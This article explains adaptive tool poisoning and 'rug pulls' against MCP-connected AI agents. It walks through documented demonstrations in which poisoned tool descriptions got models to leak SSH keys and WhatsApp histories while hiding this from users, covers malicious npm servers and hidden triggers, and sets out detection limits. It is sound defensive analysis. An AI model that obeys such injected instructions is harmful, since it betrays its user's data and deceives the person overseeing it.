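# Adaptive tool poisoning: tool servers that pass inspection and change later

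## How an agent gets its tools, and what an approval covers

Adaptive tool poisoning is an attack on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling outside programs. These programs offer tools with written descriptions, which the model reads to decide whether and how to use each tool. In the attack, a malicious program supplies harmless descriptions during inspection and harmful ones later. Suppose an office adds a text-formatting tool to its AI assistant on a Monday. An employee reads and approves a description of a tool that tidies headings and spacing, and for the next few days the tool works as described. On Friday, although nobody has installed anything or looked at the tool since Monday, it arrives with a longer description that instructs the model to fetch a file of passwords from the user's machine and pass it to the tool along with the text.

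Agents usually get such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in November 2024. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to the protocol, calls it the de facto standard for connecting agents to tools and data. In *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), Anthropic reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits. Automated builds inflate such counts, so the figure indicates heavy use by developers but is a poor measure of how many people have a server connected.

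### Host, client and server

An agent gets its tools through a host, a server and a client. The host is the application that runs the model, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The server is the outside program that offers the tools. The client is a part of the host that holds the connection to one server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives the example of Visual Studio Code, which creates one client when it connects to the server of Sentry, an error-monitoring service, and a second when it connects to a server for local files. The text formatter would be another server with its own client.

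The model has no direct connection to any server. The host passes text between them, so everything a server sends the model first goes through software on the user's side, which could check it.

### One session, step by step

A session here means a stretch of work with the agent. It begins when the client connects to a server, either by starting a program on the user's machine or by reaching one over the network. The client may first ask which protocol versions and features the server supports. Earlier versions of the protocol required an opening handshake and defined their own sessions, but the July 2026 revision removed both, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026).

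The client then sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tool definitions. Each definition contains a name, a description and an input schema, which formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts. It may also contain a display title, icons, an output schema and "annotations", which are the server's own description of how the tool behaves. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The formatter's whole definition might be a name, a one-sentence description and one text argument.

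Next the host gathers the definitions from all connected servers into a single registry that the model can read. The registry lists the formatter's description alongside the definitions of the e-mail tool and the file tool, which other people wrote. Friday's instruction can therefore expose a password file even if the formatter cannot access files, because the model can read the file with the file tool and pass the contents to the formatter as an argument.

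To use a tool, the model outputs the tool's name and a set of arguments. The host intercepts this output, and the client sends it to the server as a `tools/call` request. The server runs the tool and returns a result, which can hold text, images, audio, links, whole documents or structured data. The host adds the result to the conversation, and the model reads it before taking its next step.

The client may ask for the list again later. The protocol lets servers change their lists, and honest servers have good reasons to do so, such as adding a feature. The server sets a freshness period for every list, in milliseconds, during which the client can reuse its stored copy. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) gives five minutes as an example and treats the period as a hint, so the server may change its tools before the period ends. After it ends, the client should fetch the list again the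 next time it needs the tools.

A server can also announce a change through the list-changed notice, though most of the specification's rules on this notice are recommendations ("should") rather than requirements ("must"). A server that has declared support for the notice should send it to clients that have subscribed, and Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) forbids sending it to any others. Clients do not have to subscribe. A client that does should treat its stored copy of the list as out of date when the notice arrives, and according to the architecture overview it "typically" requests the new list. The notice does not specify which tool changed or how, and the rules on caching and subscriptions do not include a step in which the user approves the new definitions.

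Products therefore handle the notice differently. Zed, a code editor, automatically reloads a server's tools when it receives the notice, a behavior Sørnes and Zubiaga added in *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification*. Users of Cursor, another editor, complained on its forum that it did not act on the notice in mid-session, so servers could not add tools after a login. Ignoring the notice gives little protection, because the client still gets the changed definition the next time it fetches the list. A malicious server can also skip the notice and return the changed definition when the client next makes an ordinary request for the list.

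### Why a description works as an instruction

A language model receives the user's request, the tool definitions and the tool results as text, and decides its next action from all of it together. A misleading tool description, unlike a misleading manual for an ordinary program, can therefore have an effect without a person acting on it. Shen and colleagues trace the danger to this arrangement, because the model chooses a tool by its description and the protocol neither limits nor checks what the description contains. The input schema has the same weakness, since each argument can also carry a free-text description. An attacker can redirect the model by putting a sentence addressed to it in any of these fields, without changing the host's code.

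Tool poisoning means putting such instructions, aimed at the model, into a tool definition. The security firm Invariant Labs described it in the spring of 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, classed it as a special form of prompt injection, which means smuggling commands to a model inside material it reads. He noted that tool poisoning is hard to catch because the model sees the text and the user normally does not.

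Shen and colleagues overstate one step when they say the specification requires a host to show the model every available tool. The protocol's documentation leaves the handling of the model to the application and lets a client with many servers load definitions as they become relevant. In such a client, the model may not read a poisoned definition for a while, but once it does, the mechanism is the same.

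A model may also read an instruction without obeying it. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026), a design for monitoring sequences of tool calls, cites a benchmark named MCPTox that tried poisoned tools on 45 real servers. The attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. This shows that a tool description can often steer a model against its user, but the rate is not a reliable estimate for models from 2026.

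### Three places where a server can change

People in the field use the term "rug pull" for any harmful change to a tool after its approval. The term covers three quite different kinds of change: to a server's definitions, to its results, and to what its code does out of sight.

The formatter's new description on Friday is a change of definition. Definitions are short texts that should stay the same unless the developer changes the tool. Anyone who kept Monday's copy can compare it with Friday's and see the added lines.

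Now suppose that the description stays the same, but the tool adds an instruction to the model at the end of the tidied text it returns. Narayan and colleagues treat this change in the results separately from poisoned definitions, and credit the security firm CyberArk with showing that both error messages and ordinary results can carry such instructions. Error messages are convenient for an attacker because the Model Context Protocol recommends that clients pass a tool's error reports to the model so that it can correct its next attempt. Results are harder to check than definitions because they differ from call to call even in honest use, so nobody has an approved copy to compare them with. A server can declare an output schema, and the client should then check results against it, but if the schema only requires text, an instruction to the model is as valid as a tidied paragraph.

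In the remaining case, only the server's code changes. The formatter keeps its description and still returns correctly tidied text, but it also sends a copy of every document to a third party. Neither the model nor the host receives anything false or unusual. This is ordinary spyware behind a tool, and a defender can find it only by examining the code or by watching which files and network addresses the running program uses.

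### Local and remote servers

How much of this a defender can examine depends on where the server runs. A local server is a program on the user's machine and usually serves a single client. A remote server runs on its operator's machines and usually serves many.

The user of a local server has the code and can keep it at a fixed version. Toolradar's practical guide *MCP Server Security* recommends naming the exact release in the command that starts the server, because a command without a version number can fetch the publisher's latest release. Fixing the version ensures that the user keeps running the code that was reviewed. That code may still behave differently on different days if its author wrote it to do so or if it downloads its descriptions from elsewhere, and the reviewer may have missed this.

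Users cannot freeze the program behind a remote server, because the operator decides what runs each day. Schneider notes in *Why MCP security is different* that the operator controls the response to every request for the tool list and can replace the descriptions without any action by the victim. A remote server may provide a version number, but that number is self-reported. Shen and colleagues count it as a separate threat that the protocol gives clients no way to verify that a tool's definition or underlying code is unchanged since the user authorised it.

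Local servers carry a risk of their own. According to the Model Context Protocol's *security best practices*, a local server runs with the same privileges as the client, so malicious code in it can read the user's files directly. The guidance recommends a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses the program can reach. A remote formatter receives only what the model sends it, so to get the password file it has to manipulate the model into sending its contents.

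### What a scan, a review and an approval look at

A static scan examines code, configuration or one copy of the tool definitions, without using the server over time. It can search a local server's code for suspect network connections and its tool descriptions for sentences that address the model. For a remote server, it can examine only the definitions the server returned at the time of the scan. A scan that passed the formatter on Monday was correct, because the description was clean that day.

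In a manual review, a person reads the same material and can ask questions that go beyond a pattern search, such as why a formatter would need network access. The reviewer may also call the tool a few times and read the results. For a remote server, the reviewer has only the tool definitions and these results, and both come from the party under review. For a local server, the reviewer can also read the code, limited by time and skill.

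The user's approval is the loosest of the checks, because "approval" covers several acts. Under the same security guidance, a client that offers to install a local server with one click must show the exact command it will run and get the user's explicit consent. The user is then approving a command, which reveals very little about what the program will do once it is running. Depending on the product, the user may also see the tools' descriptions when the host first loads them. Willison reported in April 2025 that some clients showed the description at first but did not alert users to later changes. Schneider, citing the research group Elastic Security Labs (2025), writes that most clients do not ask for approval again when a description changes, so the user has consented only to the old description. Both observations date from 2025, and individual products may have improved since.

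The only approval on Friday is for a single call. The specification recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a call and that the client should show the arguments before sending them. Willison advises treating these recommendations as requirements. An employee who reads the prompt on Friday would find the contents of a password file among the arguments of a text formatter, which is hard to explain innocently. But Shen and colleagues list approval fatigue as a threat, because people who face many such requests learn to click through them. The prompt also appears before the call, so it can show the employee what is about to leave the machine, but not the text that will come back to the model or any copy that the server's code may send elsewhere.

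## 2025: demonstrations and first incidents

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025, reported the first public experiments with tool poisoning. The firm's researchers had carried out two attacks on the code editor Cursor. The confirmation prompt did not protect the user because it did not show what the call contained.

In one of them, the researchers built a tool that adds two numbers but also takes a free-text note, which addition doesn't need. The tool's description told the model to read two files on the user's machine and copy their contents into the note. One file was Cursor's list of MCP servers, which often contains credentials for other services, and the other was a private key for logging in to remote computers. The description also told the model to leave the files out of its reply and talk about arithmetic instead. The model complied. Cursor asked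 the user to confirm the call, but the dialog showed little more than the tool's name, and even the expanded view left out the key.

In the other attack, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted e-mail server, which they had not modified, and to a malicious server that again offered an addition tool. The addition tool's description falsely stated that the e-mail tool had to send all mail to the attacker's address. The model sent every message there, even when the user had named a different recipient, and mentioned this only in the arguments of the tool call. Invariant Labs calls the technique "shadowing". The user never has to use the malicious tool, so the record of the conversation may show only trusted tools.

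Neither attack involved a change after approval. The notice described that possibility separately, as a "rug pull", and compared it with a known problem at PyPI, the public index of Python software, where a publisher can upload a clean package and add harmful code later. *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit that reproduces attacks on MCP agents, credits Invariant Labs with proposing the rug pull first, but misdates the notice to 6 April.

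Invariant Labs listed Anthropic, OpenAI and the automation service Zapier among the providers open to tool poisoning, but it tested only Cursor in its two experiments and did not report how many attempts failed. It recommended that clients show users the full tool descriptions, pin servers and tools to approved versions, and restrict the flow of data between servers. The firm was also promoting its own software for restricting that flow. This commercial interest is a reason to treat its broader claims with care, but it gives little reason to doubt the attacks themselves, because the firm published the descriptions in full and anyone could repeat the tests.

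### A tool that changed at its second launch

Six days later the same firm, Invariant Labs, demonstrated the rug pull in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). It connected an agent to two servers, a trusted one that let the agent read and send the user's WhatsApp messages and a malicious one that offered a "fact of the day".

At installation, the user saw a tool with a one-line description saying it returned a random fact, and it did. Neither a scanner nor a careful reader would have found anything suspicious in that description.

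The malicious server sent a different description the second time it started. The new description instructed the model, when using the WhatsApp tool, to replace the recipient of any outgoing message with the attacker's number and add the user's chat history. The user saw nothing at this stage because clients at the time did not report changed descriptions.

Cursor then asked the user to confirm what looked like an ordinary WhatsApp message. The dialog named the trusted tool and showed the recipient only as a phone number, which people who rely on their contact list may be unable to check. The message seemed to be a short greeting because the stolen history was far to the right of the visible text and Cursor hid the scrollbar. A user could have found it by scrolling sideways, but had no obvious reason to.

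The fact tool's own code did nothing harmful, and the agent never had to call it. Invariant Labs points out that sandboxing the malicious server would therefore not have helped. A network monitor would also have had little to detect, since the data left through WhatsApp. The model could pass on the history only if it had already fetched the user's chats in that session. The researchers reported a successful attack without a success rate, so the demonstration shows that the switch was possible but not how reliably it worked.

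On 9 April the researchers added an experiment without a malicious server. They sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions for the model. When the model listed the user's chats, it read the instructions and leaked the user's contacts. This attack was harder, because the earlier instructions failed until the researchers adapted them to the new context. They suggest that developers may train models to give tool results less authority than tool descriptions, or that results may be less prominent in what the model reads. They tested neither explanation, but if either is right, an attacker gains something by changing a description instead of a result.

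### Alerts as a remedy

Willison responded to the WhatsApp demonstration on 9 April. He considered prompt injection in general unsolved, but thought clients could prevent this part of it. He recommended that they show users every tool description at the start and alert them if one changes.

The argument holds for the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated. The server had to send the client two descriptions, a clean one to win approval and a harmful one to influence the model. A client that had kept the first could have stopped at the second launch and shown the user the new text. Its rules about WhatsApp recipients would have looked out of place to most people in a tool for random facts.

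An alert does not help, however, if a tool's description is harmful from the start and the user approves it without reading it, or if hostile text arrives in a message. Willison asked what would happen if a stranger sent the WhatsApp user a message addressed to the model, and Invariant Labs answered with an added experiment. He admitted that he did not know what to suggest for the wider problem, but he did advise client makers to stop hiding scrollbars.

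### Before any tool call

On 21 April, the security firm Trail of Bits warned in *Jumping the line* (2025) that a malicious server can influence a model before anyone calls one of its tools, because the model normally reads the server's tool descriptions once the client has connected. The firm named this "line jumping" and noted that other researchers called it tool poisoning.

Its example was a tool that supposedly described the user's computer. The tool's description contained the false claim that the machine ran an unusual operating system on which every command needed a special prefix. The prefix was itself a command that opened the user's home folder to every account on the machine. The clients that Trail of Bits tested, including Claude Desktop, followed the instruction when they used other tools.

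The protocol requires users to consent before a tool runs, but by then the model has already read the tool's description. Separating servers does not stop the attack either, because the model can follow one server's instructions while using another. The description influences the model before any tool call, but in Trail of Bits' example the folder opens only when the model runs a command through another tool, and a client can ask for confirmation at that point. The firm therefore slightly overstates its case in writing that the attack happens before any tool call. It expects little from such a prompt, because many editors let users turn on automatic execution and people tend to consult an assistant about commands they do not know well, which makes a harmful addition harder for them to notice.

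A changed tool description can affect the model as soon as the client passes it on. A check at the next call to that tool may come too late, or may never happen if the tool isn't called, as in the fact-of-the-day example. The client has to check the tool list after it arrives and before the model reads it. Trail of Bits recommended "trust on first use", in which the client records what it saw at the first connection and warns the user or an administrator when a tool is new or its description differs. This is close to Willison's proposal.

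Two days later, Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) described another attack that lies dormant. The tool description instructs the model to wait until the user types a certain phrase, then forward the whole conversation to the attacker. This description never changes and includes the trigger condition, so a scanner or reviewer can find the condition before the first use. Invariant Labs' server kept its condition in its own code and sent the harmful text only later, so inspecting the first tool list could not have revealed it.

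### July and August: Cursor's approved configuration

In the April demonstrations, the altered text came from a server. Three months later, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), researchers at the security company Check Point, found that an attacker could get the same advantage from a file in the user's own project. In *CVE-2025-54136*, they named the flaw "MCPoison". The title includes the flaw's number in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

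A Cursor project can include a configuration file that lists MCP servers, each with a name, a command that starts the server, and optional arguments. When a user opened a project with a new server entry, Cursor asked for approval. It then tied the approval to the name alone and did not check whether the command or its arguments had changed.

Programmers often share such files through a common repository. In the attack, someone with write access to the repository added an entry with a harmless command, and a colleague opened the project and approved it. The attacker then put a different command under the same name. When the colleague next synchronised the project or reopened Cursor, the editor ran the new command without asking, and did so again each time the colleague opened the project. The researchers used a command that gave them remote control of the colleague's machine.

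Cursor itself ran the command, so no model had to misread anything. The flaw's official title, recorded in GCVE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), uses the term "MCP Server Definitions" for what was modified, which means the entries in the configuration file, not tool definitions.

According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the attacker needed either permission to write to an active branch of a repository whose servers the victim had already approved, or the ability to write files on the victim's machine. This ruled out a stranger on the internet, but not a dishonest colleague or someone who had taken over a colleague's account. The security company Tenable lists the severity as 7.2 out of 10 and states that nobody exploited the flaw before its disclosure.

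Check Point reported the problem to Cursor's developers on 16 July 2025, and they released version 1.3 on 29 July. The CVE record appeared on 1 August, and Check Point published its account on 5 August. The release notes did not mention the flaw, so Charikov and colleagues tested the new version. They found that any change to an entry, even one added space, now triggered a prompt and took effect only if the user accepted it.

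This is the alert that Willison and Trail of Bits had asked for, applied to the configuration file. It covers only changes to the file's text. The program that an entry starts can change while the entry stays the same, for instance when the command names no version. In September, publishers made two packages harmful by releasing new versions.

### September: postmark-mcp

Companies use Postmark to send e-mail. On 15 September 2025 a developer with no connection to Postmark uploaded `postmark-mcp` to npm, the main public registry of JavaScript software. The package let an AI assistant send mail through a Postmark account. The security company Koi, which discovered the attack, counted fifteen releases that worked as described. From version 1.0.16 on, the package also sent a blind copy of every message to an address the developer controlled. Koi called it the first malicious MCP server found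 in real use.

The model and its user had almost no way to notice the attack. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* reproduces the code of version 1.0.18, and the only notable difference from the harmless 1.0.15 is the line that adds the hidden recipient. The tool's input schema has no field for blind copies, so a confirmation prompt would have listed only the arguments the user expected. The result returned to the model confirmed delivery and named only the intended recipient. Since the attack put no instructions into a description, a scan for tool poisoning would have found nothing, no matter when it was run. Snyk classes the attack as a backdoor in code, distinct from attacks through prompts. The hidden recipient could appear in mail logs, which both companies advised users to check.

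The package's fifteen clean releases covered about two days. Snyk's timeline puts every release from 1.0.0 to 1.0.18 between 15 and 17 September, and The Hacker News (2025) dates the malicious version to 17 September. Accounts of the case often stress the trust that the developer had built up beforehand, and Koi wrote of tools that can be legitimate for months and become part of a team's daily work. The clean releases gave this package a respectable version history, but not a long record of use.

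Users probably trusted the package largely because of its name. The developer had copied the code of Postmark's own server, which was public on GitHub, and published it on npm under the same name. Postmark stated that it had no part in the package and had not published its server on npm before the incident. A user who looked for the package in Postmark's documentation could therefore have become suspicious on the first day, before any harmful code existed. Checking the developer's background would have been less useful, since Koi found a real name and a profile full of legitimate projects.

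Nobody has published a count of victims. Koi's "guestimate" is 3,000 to 15,000 stolen e-mails a day. Koi assumed that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, that each of the resulting 300 installations belonged to a different organisation, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 e-mails a day.

Of these numbers, only the download count was measured. The Hacker News gives 1,643 downloads for the package's whole life, so the weekly figure covers nearly all of them and is not a rate that continued for months. Some of those downloads were of clean versions, and automated systems also fetch packages. On the other hand, Snyk raises the possibility that a single company with an automated agent could send far more than 50 messages a day. Koi's range could therefore be too high or too low, and is best read as an illustration of how quickly copied emails can add up from one line of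 code.

The malicious package was available on npm for about eight days. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) dates Koi's report to 25 September, by which time the package was gone. Koi had asked the developer for an explanation but got none, and he then deleted the package. The deletion stopped new installs from npm, but copies already installed kept sending him email until their owners removed them.

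### A package turned malicious by an update

Five days after its first report, Koi described another case, the package `@lanyer640/mcp-runcommand-server`, which let an assistant run commands on the user's computer. Its publisher uploaded it on 6 September and released the malicious update on 30 September. According to Koi, it was installed hundreds of times in between. The package stayed clean for 24 days, much longer than `postmark-mcp` did.

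From version 1.0.6, the package opened a "reverse shell", a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's through which the attacker could type commands. A script opened one during installation, so even someone who installed the update only to evaluate it gave the attacker access. The server opened another whenever it ran. The command tool still worked and returned correct output, so trying it out would not have exposed the attack.

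Checkmarx's *NPM Malware Alert* confirms the main facts. Bruno Dias, a researcher at the security company, reported the package to npm on 1 October, one day after the update, and npm removed it. Checkmarx judged from the publisher's npm account and the sequence of releases that the publisher had planned the attack from the start, rather than losing control of an honest project.

Koi called the original version "completely legitimate", but Dias found that the earlier releases ran any command they received without checking who had sent it. These releases contained no backdoor but were dangerous to use. A reviewer who read version 1.0.5 closely would have had grounds to reject it, whatever its author intended.

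Other malicious servers that autumn were less well hidden. *3 Malicious MCP servers found on PyPI* (Korolevski, 2025) described packages that all opened a reverse shell and had about 1,600 downloads in total. Their documentation said, in Chinese, that the server would connect to a specified address when it started. Korolevski, a researcher at the software company JFrog, suspected that this disclosure was meant to make the connection look innocent. Users could have avoided these packages by reading the documentation before installing them.

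### What a comparison of versions could have caught

The WhatsApp demonstration, the Cursor flaw and the two npm packages all involve harm after approval, but they differ in what changed and who could have noticed.

| Case | What changed | What set it off | Who could have seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp demonstration, April | The tool definition | The server's second launch | A client that compared the two tool lists |
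| MCPoison, July and August | An entry in Cursor's configuration file | An edit by someone with write access | Cursor, or a colleague who read the file's history |
| `postmark-mcp`, September | The server's code | A new release | Anyone who compared the releases, or a user who checked the mail logs |
| `mcp-runcommand-server`, September | The server's code and its installation script | A new release | Anyone who compared the releases, or a monitor of outgoing connections |

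Both npm packages changed in public, and each harmful version had its own version number, so a defender could compare its files with those of the previous version. For `postmark-mcp`, the comparison would have shown an unexplained e-mail address in the code that sends mail. For the command server, it would have shown a new installation script and a connection to a fixed address. Spotting either change takes little expertise. Koi claimed that no traditional security tool would have flagged the change to `postmark-mcp`. That may be true of tools that look for known malware, but an ordinary file comparison shows the added line.

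The comparison has to take place before the new version runs. A user whose start command fetches the latest release runs the harmful code before having a chance to read it. With the command server, even installation was too late, so a reviewer would have had to download the files and read them without installing them. The version number also has to come from the registry. In the code that Snyk published, release 1.0.18 of `postmark-mcp` still reports its version to clients as 1.0.0, so a client that relied on that number would have missed every update.

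Comparing releases would not have exposed the server in the WhatsApp demonstration, because the same program sent the clean description at its first launch and the harmful one at its second. A reviewer could have found both descriptions in the server's code, but if the server had been remote, the reviewer would have seen only the first, clean tool list.

Later research tends to group these cases together. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) cites `postmark-mcp` and MCPoison as evidence that attacks on trust built up over time are "no longer theoretical". This is true in the broad sense that people approved something harmless and later ran something harmful. But the paper studies a server that counts its calls and changes its behaviour at a set number, while in both precedents a person made the change. In MCPoison, a person edited Cursor's configuration file, and in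 `postmark-mcp`, a person published each harmful npm release. Of the four cases in the table, only Invariant Labs' test server changed on a condition in its own code.

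## Triggers, and what one inspection can miss

Invariant Labs' fact-of-the-day server changed its description when it started for the second time. A restart is only one of the conditions an author can write into a server. To compare them, treat whatever the server returns, whether a tool list or a result, as a function of four inputs:

answer = f(request, stored state, time, caller)

The request is the client's message, including any arguments. The stored state is anything the server has kept from earlier, such as a counter or a file. The time comes from the server's clock, and the caller means everything the server can learn about the account and machine that sent the request.

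An honest server's answers can depend on the request, the stored state, the date and the user's account. A calendar tool returns different appointments on different days, a task list depends on what the user saved, and a company's server may offer extra tools to administrators. In a malicious server, some combinations of these inputs produce a harmful answer, and the trigger is the condition that selects those combinations. An inspector who only queries the server tests just a few combinations, using one or two requests, little stored state, a single day and the inspector's own account.

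The protocol's July 2026 revision leaves all four inputs in place. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) lists a "stateless core" among the revision's improvements. This means the protocol no longer has to track sessions, but an operator can still keep a count in a database. The revision also builds in authorization through OAuth, a standard way for users to grant a program access to an account. A remote server can use the account to tell callers apart reliably.

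### What can set off the change

In the table, "proposed" marks a trigger that a server could use but that played no part in the 2025 incidents.

| Trigger | Inspection that misses it | Test that can expose it | Status for MCP servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of calls | A scan that lists the tools and calls none | Many calls from one account, with a check of the list and the results after each | Observed in the Deadbugz campaign of August 2026 |
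| Elapsed time or a restart | Any inspection that ends in one sitting | Restarts, later visits, or a sandbox with its clock set forward | Restart demonstrated in April 2025; timer proposed |
| User action | A few calls with dummy arguments | Realistic tasks with varied arguments | Demonstrated with the condition in the description; proposed with the condition in the server's code |
| Traffic pattern or caller identity | Any inspection that differs visibly from ordinary use | A comparison of the inspector's copy with copies that ordinary users received | Proposed; long observed on the web |
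| The operator's command | Every inspection before the command | Continued checks after approval | Observed as new releases of npm packages |

The Deadbugz campaign used a three-call trigger, and researchers have built servers with longer counts to test defences. *MCPShield* (2026), a design for adjusting an agent's trust in a server over time, describes a weather server that switches at a random point between the 5th and the 15th call. A tester who stops after four calls never sees the switch. If all eleven positions are equally likely, ten calls expose it 55% of the time, and fifteen always do. After the switch, the server keeps advertising its harmless tools but runs malicious ones behind them, so the tester has to examine what the calls do as well as the tool list. A tester who opens a new account for each session may restart the count each time.

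Time-based triggers are harder to test on a remote server, because an outside tester can't set its clock forward. *Exposed by Design* (2026), an automated assessment of servers on the public internet, requests the tool list twice, with either a 30-second wait or a single tool call in between. That would catch a server that changes at the first call, but not one that waits for three calls or a week. The test also reports a rug pull only if the server changed its tools without sending the list-changed notice, so it misses a malicious server that announces its change. It compares each tool's name and a fingerprint of its schema. If that fingerprint leaves out the tool's main description, the test would miss changes to the field that Invariant Labs' server altered.

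When a trigger depends on user actions, its condition can be in the tool's description or in the server's code. Trail of Bits' April 2025 example had it in the description, in plain view. A condition in the server's code is better hidden, but it can use only the information the server receives. The remote formatter from the opening example receives only the text the model sends it, not the rest of the conversation, so its trigger would have to depend on that text. A tester who sends it three lines of filler may never satisfy the condition, and no tester can try every possible document.

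A trigger can depend on the caller's identity, which a server can infer from the account, the network address and the timing of requests. A scanner that fetches the tool list from a data centre every night and never calls a tool looks very different from an office worker. Inspectors can check for this kind of trigger by comparing what different callers receive. A difference proves little by itself, because administrators may legitimately get tools that other employees do not.

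When the trigger is the operator's own command, no earlier test can reveal it, because the condition may exist only in the operator's plans. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, describes an attacker who runs a useful, well-documented service until people depend on it, then adds a backdoor through a remote update. *MCPThreatHive* (2026), which presents a system for collecting information on MCP threats, likewise notes that a server may behave entirely differently after an audit than it did during one. The publishers of the two malicious npm packages made their changes in numbered releases, which left a public record, but an operator can change a remote server without leaving one.

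### What a run of clean sessions proves

Suppose a tester has a complete record of 20 sessions with the remote formatter, and all of them are clean. A harmless formatter would produce this record, but so would one that returns harmful output only under a condition those sessions never met, so the tester cannot tell from the record which program is running. A longer test rules out more conditions but never all of them, and the operator can replace the program the day after the test ends. A tester can therefore reject a remote server after one harmful answer but cannot prove it safe with any finite number of clean ones.

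Testing can still show that frequent misbehaviour is unlikely, but it can easily miss problems that occur rarely. If a server misbehaves at random in 1% of its sessions, and each session is independent of the others, a tester who runs 20 sessions has about an 82% chance (0.99^20) of missing the problem.

To bring the miss rate under 5%, the tester needs a number of sessions *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is less than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* > ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, which is about 298.1, so the tester needs 299 sessions. The requirement grows roughly in proportion as the misbehaviour becomes rarer:

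| Share of sessions with misbehaviour | Chance that 20 sessions miss it | Sessions needed for a miss rate under 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

The same calculation can be run backwards to find which rates of misbehavior a clean test rules out. After 20 clean sessions, a tester can rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only servers that misbehave in more than about 14% of sessions. After 299 clean sessions the limit falls to 1%, but a service with 10,000 sessions a day could still have 100 bad ones daily. The chance that a server is malicious also depends on how common malicious servers are among those under test, which the tester can't learn from the sessions themselves, so a 5% miss rate doesn't mean a 5% chance that the server is malicious.

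Real triggers are seldom random, so a calculation that assumes they are can underestimate or overestimate the chance of detection. If a server changes after three calls from the same account, 299 one-call sessions from 299 new accounts will all be clean, while a single session of more than three calls would expose the change. For the same effort, a tester generally learns more by varying the accounts, dates, arguments and session lengths than by repeating one short script.

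Even a varied test fails if the server recognises the inspector. The 1% rate then applies only to other people, and the inspector sees clean sessions however many are run. If the server recognises the inspector in nine sessions out of ten and behaves well in those, the rate the inspector faces drops from 1% to 0.1%, and the number of sessions needed rises from 299 to 2,995. This assumes that each session gives the inspector a new chance of going unrecognised, which may not be true if the inspector always uses the same network address.

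The tester can try to look like an ordinary user by using a common client, an ordinary account and real tasks. Recording what users' own clients receive is more dependable, because a server cannot influence a client with a harmful description without sending it that description. The record may come too late for the first victim, but it can protect later users.

### Cloaked pages, sleeping apps and dated viruses

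Search engines faced the same problem long before AI agents existed. Some site owners showed a search engine's crawler one page and human visitors another, which is called cloaking. In *Cloak of Visibility* (2016), Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues looked for cloaking by fetching the same addresses with different browsers and from different networks, then comparing the results. Comparing the tool lists that a server gives to different callers applies the same method.

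App stores have faced apps that turn harmful when their operator sends a command. For *Jekyll on iOS* (2013), Wang, Lu and colleagues wrote an iPhone app with planted flaws, and Apple's reviewers accepted it. The researchers could then exploit the flaws remotely to make the app run its existing code in a new, harmful order. The reviewers had access to the whole app, but the harmful sequence didn't exist until the researchers sent the command.

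Triggers based on the date are older still. The Michelangelo virus, discovered in 1991, destroyed data on infected computers only on 6 March. Anyone watching an infected machine on another day could see the virus spread but not the damage it would do. *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware* (Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues, 2008) describes a system that looks for such triggers in a program's code. It treats inputs such as the date as unknowns, follows the branches that depend on them, and works out which values lead into each branch. An analyst can then supply those values and watch the hidden behaviour without waiting for the right day.

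### When the running code is available and complete

Code analysis is the main answer to the argument that a finite set of tests can miss a trigger. A tester who sees only the server's responses has to find the trigger by chance, but a reviewer with the code can look for the condition, then recreate it in a sandbox and confirm the change. Launching Invariant Labs' server twice would be enough to reveal its change.

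No algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it will ever do something harmful, a limit that follows from a proof Alan Turing published in 1936. A reviewer has an easier task, because they only have to judge one program and can reject code that is too complicated to follow.

This advantage applies mainly to local servers, and only if somebody does the reading. A program with a fixed version can still contain two descriptions, so *A Remote MCP Server Can Rug Pull You* (Totten, 2026) overstates the case in claiming that a local server's definitions change only when the user changes them.

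The code also has to be complete, and an exact version number for a server may not fix the versions of its dependencies, the outside packages that its code relies on. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports a case that James Lagermann of the security company Corelight found on an administrator's workstation in the company's lab. The configuration named one exact release of an MCP server and did not change for five weeks, but in that time the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the MCP software kit and the package that handles cryptography.

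The cause was the launcher, a program that downloads a Python package and runs it. It installed the right release of the server but ignored the project's lock file, which lists the exact version and fingerprint of every dependency. Whenever the launcher rebuilt the server's environment, it chose dependencies again from the public index. A reviewer who had read the server's own code on the first day would not have seen all the code that ran on the last day. Nothing in the account suggests that any of the 15 sets of dependencies was malicious. But an attacker who took over one dependency could add a trigger, or an immediate attack, without changing the server's version number.

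Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry at every launch, install or build of the software image. This is a convenience sample, so the share may differ elsewhere, but it shows that the problem extends well beyond one machine.

Corelight froze five servers by installing each once from its lock file, launching it directly and turning off update checks. Over the next two weeks the five started 457 times, and the list of installed packages matched the original every time. But Help Net Security notes that on the day the team froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched, and some of these affected security. Someone therefore has to review and install updates for a frozen server.

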